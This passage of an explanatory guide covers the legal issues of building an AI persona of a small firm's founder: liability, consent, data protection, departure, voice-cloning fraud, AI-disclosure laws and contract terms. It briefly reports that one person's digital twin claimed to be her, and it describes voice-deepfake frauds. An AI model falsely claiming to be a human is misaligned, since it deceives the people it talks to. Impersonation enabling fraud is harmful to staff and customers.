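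DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling by June 2026. The following month, Google lost an attempt to end a defamation suit over its AI's statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable. Under a California statute, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

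The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) likewise tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance protects consumers, so it would cover a persona that talked to boat owners but mostly not one that wrote to marinas. Quayside's dealings with marinas would fall under the ordinary law of contract and misrepresentation.

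Inside the company, the harder question is often whose instructions count. Kenny Pyle of SHRM asks whom an employee should follow when a chief executive's clone and the employee's manager disagree. Quayside can settle this with one sentence in its staff rules saying that the manager decides and that nothing the persona writes is an order, an approval or a promise about pay.

### The founder's consent

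Joan agreed to have her conference talks recorded, but that doesn't cover a synthetic voice that can say anything. Her legal control over such a voice depends on where she is. British law gives people no general right to their own voice or likeness. Joan could rely on data protection law, because recordings of her and emails about her are her personal data, or on *passing off*, a claim against someone who falsely suggests that she endorses a product.

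Several US states give more direct protection. Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats a simulation of someone's voice like the voice itself and can apply to companies whose tools exist mainly to copy a particular person without permission. In California, a contract for personal or professional services can't validly grant the right to use a digital replica in place of someone's own work if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. The rule came out of disputes about actors, but its wording is broad enough to cover an executive. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a *voiceprint*, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. The numerical description that some cloning systems make from a recording might count as a voiceprint, though the recording itself doesn't.

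The persona could also expose Joan to personal liability. In English law, a director isn't normally liable for a negligent statement made on the company's behalf unless they took personal responsibility for it. If the persona writes "You have my word on this" in Joan's name, a disappointed customer could argue that Joan did. It would be safer for the persona to write "Quayside's policy is", even though Joan would never use that phrase.

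### Employees and customers in the archive

Joan's nine years of email include messages from her 11 colleagues and from everyone who has left Quayside. They wrote to her to get work done, and few would have expected an AI to be trained on their messages. Under the UK GDPR, which closely follows the EU's data protection law, Quayside needs a lawful basis for this new use and has to tell people about it before it starts.

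Employees' consent is a weak legal basis, because regulators doubt that someone can freely refuse their employer. Quayside would more likely rely on *legitimate interests*. It would have to name a real purpose, show that the messages are necessary for it, and weigh that purpose against the effect on the people who wrote them. Answering engineers' questions from old design discussions could pass this test, but imitating how Joan comforted a colleague after a bereavement probably couldn't. Using health details requires a further legal justification, which Quayside is unlikely to have for a software persona.

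Employees can object to this use of their data, and they can ask for a copy of what Quayside holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month. The copy should include what the persona's memory store has recorded as well as the original emails. If the data is in a model's weights, neither Quayside nor the vendor can list it. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a trained model may count as personal data, depending on how easily someone could extract information about people from it.

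Sensay, a startup that makes AI replicas of employees, told Verdict that it builds them from emails, WhatsApp messages, Slack and documents. It was adding filters so that employees could decide how much personal data to include, and it excludes some private data from all training. These filters protect the employee being copied, but they give no control to the other people in the email threads.

One of them is the manager of Wexcombe Marina. His name, phone number and heart operation are his personal data, and he can ask Quayside to delete them even though he never had an account with the persona vendor. Quayside can refuse in some cases, such as when it has to keep his invoices for the tax authorities, but that doesn't justify leaving them in a sales persona's training data. If Quayside deletes something, it generally has to pass the request on to the vendor, and earlier tests show that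 the request is hard to carry out once a model has learned from the data.

Data protection law doesn't cover the £310 price because it concerns a business, not a person. A confidentiality clause in the contract with Wexcombe might cover it, so Quayside should check its customer contracts as well as its privacy notice before uploading anything.

The vendor normally acts as a *processor*, which may use the data only on Quayside's instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends. If the vendor uses the data to train a shared model for its own benefit, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis. A vague clause about "improving our services" can make this change easy to miss.

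### After the founder leaves

Suppose Joan sells her shares and joins a competitor. Quayside probably owns most of what the persona was built from, since British and US law usually give an employer the copyright in what an employee writes for the job. But if Joan wrote the early code before the company existed and never signed it over, she still owns it.

Owning Joan's emails doesn't entitle Quayside to keep writing new ones as her. Each would suggest that she still works there and agrees with the company, and customers who didn't know she had left could reasonably keep relying on her word. For this reason, apparent authority in agency law can outlast the job, until outsiders have reason to know that it has ended. The company would do best to stop using her name and voice on her last day and tell customers that she has left. It could keep the design notes in a role persona that reports Joan's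 2021 decisions with their dates.

If Joan instead set up the persona in a personal account, she could leave the company with a searchable copy of Quayside's product plans and a persona that answers questions about them. The company should hold the account from the start, with a separate one for anything Joan wants to keep, such as her published talks.

The same questions arise after Joan dies, when she can no longer answer them. UK data protection law covers only living people, so her family would have little control over the copy unless she had left instructions or a contract. California restricts digital replicas of performers and other well-known people after their death, but the founder of a 12-person software firm might not qualify.

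### A voice in someone else's hands

Someone could copy Joan's voice from a recording of any of her talks, without stealing her persona. Personal AI asks for two minutes of speech, but Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a model called VALL-E could imitate a speaker from three seconds, and OpenAI described a system in 2024 that used 15 seconds.

A stolen voice model is still valuable to a thief. It was probably trained on hours of clean recordings, it can be made to say anything, and the thief keeps a copy even if the vendor deletes its own. Joan can't change her voice the way she could change a leaked password. The worst case is a stolen login to the whole persona, which would give the thief both the voice and the facts that make a call believable, such as the bookkeeper's name and the amount of the last invoice.

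Voice fraud already works on experienced people. In February 2025, callers in Italy imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, apparently with AI, and asked business leaders for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police later froze in the Netherlands. The following month, a finance director in Singapore transferred about US$499,000 after a video call with a fake version of his company's chief executive. The authorities recovered the money.

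An official double could make such fraud easier by getting staff used to a synthetic boss. Ben Colman of Reality Defender told PYMNTS that executives who use avatars are "training their stakeholders that synthetic people are trustworthy". His company sells deepfake detection, but the argument is reasonable. National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026) says that courts have become more willing to hold companies responsible for protecting customers from fraudsters.

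Quayside's best protection is a payment rule that works even when staff can't recognise a fake. Whoever gets a request to pay money or change bank details should phone back on a number the company already has, and a second person should approve the payment. The rule has to apply to Joan's requests as well, because a caller using her voice will ask for an exception. Her persona should never handle payments, so that staff can treat any such request from it as fraud.

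### Telling people they face an AI

Whether a company must reveal its persona depends on where the listener is and what the persona is doing. These are some of the main laws now in force.

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | A company may not hide that an online account is a bot in order to deceive someone into a purchase or influence a vote |
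| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | A business must admit that its system is AI if a consumer clearly asks. Some licensed professions must say so first in high-risk conversations |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Commercial use of a person's voice, real or simulated, needs permission |
| California's replica contract rule | January 2025 | Contracts must describe a replica's uses, unless the person had a lawyer or union |
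| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business must give clear notice if a reasonable consumer might take its chatbot for a human |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and deepfakes need a label |

Article 50 has the widest reach, because it can apply to a British or American company whose persona talks to people in the EU. The company that builds the system must design it to identify itself as an AI. The company that uses it must label *deepfakes*, which under the Act include realistic audio or video of a real person that would falsely seem authentic. Both disclosures must come no later than a person's first interaction or exposure. Sidhu's listeners waited half an hour for that disclosure, so a European bank that copied his demonstration today would probably break the rule. Fines can reach €15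 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small firms.

The same article requires AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video they generate. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market a few more months to comply with this requirement. The duty to label text applies only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newsletter that the marketing persona drafts and Priya approves would therefore rarely need a label in the EU.

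The rules for telephone sales are stricter. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the federal robocall law, so a sales call that uses one generally needs the recipient's prior written consent. Telling the recipient at the start of the call that the voice is AI doesn't replace that consent.

These laws differ enough that a small firm would find it easier to label every persona everywhere, even though readers rate labelled answers lower. The persona also has to tell the truth when someone asks what it is. Nihill's digital twin once claimed to be her, so it would be unsuitable for customers in Utah.

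### What the contract should settle

A founder persona needs two agreements, one between the founder and the company and another between the company and the vendor. Joan isn't a party to the second, so she can't rely on it to protect her unless it gives her rights of her own. As founder, she might end up signing the first for both sides, so another director should sign for Quayside and she should take her own legal advice.

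Mark Thomas, an IT governance consultant who built his own digital twin, told IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* that its guardrails took five weeks. They set out what the twin can access, which decisions it may make, and when it has to pass a decision to a human. He thinks such twins aren't yet ready to deal directly with clients or employees. Joan's CTO persona would deal with employees, so its limits should be narrow. They might look like this:

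| Term | What Joan and Quayside could agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | The persona answers questions about product design. It doesn't discuss prices, pay or a sale of the company, and it can't agree to anything |
| Audience | Only Quayside's engineers may use it, each with their own login. Joan must approve any new group in writing |
| Approval | It may quote documents Joan has cleared. A named senior engineer decides anything those documents don't answer |
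| Correction | Joan can have a wrong answer blocked within one working day, and Quayside tells everyone who received it |
| Expiry | Permission lasts 12 months and ends at once if Joan leaves or withdraws it. Her voice needs separate permission |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of expiry, the vendor deletes the documents, summaries, memories, adapter, recordings and voice model, and gives a date for the backups |

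The vendor's contract should repeat the deletion terms, forbid training on Quayside's data for other customers, and require notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, since a new model can behave differently with the same documents. The contract can also make the vendor pay for some of the losses its software causes, but Quayside remains answerable to its customers, as the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance makes clear.

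Both agreements should also say who keeps the logs. If an engineer claims that "Joan" approved a design, Quayside needs a record of the question, the answer, the passages the persona retrieved and the model version. Air Canada lost partly because it brought so little evidence. But logs also hold personal data, so they need their own deletion date, perhaps after a year. Private rehearsals could be exempt from logging, as long as nobody may cite one as Joan's decision.
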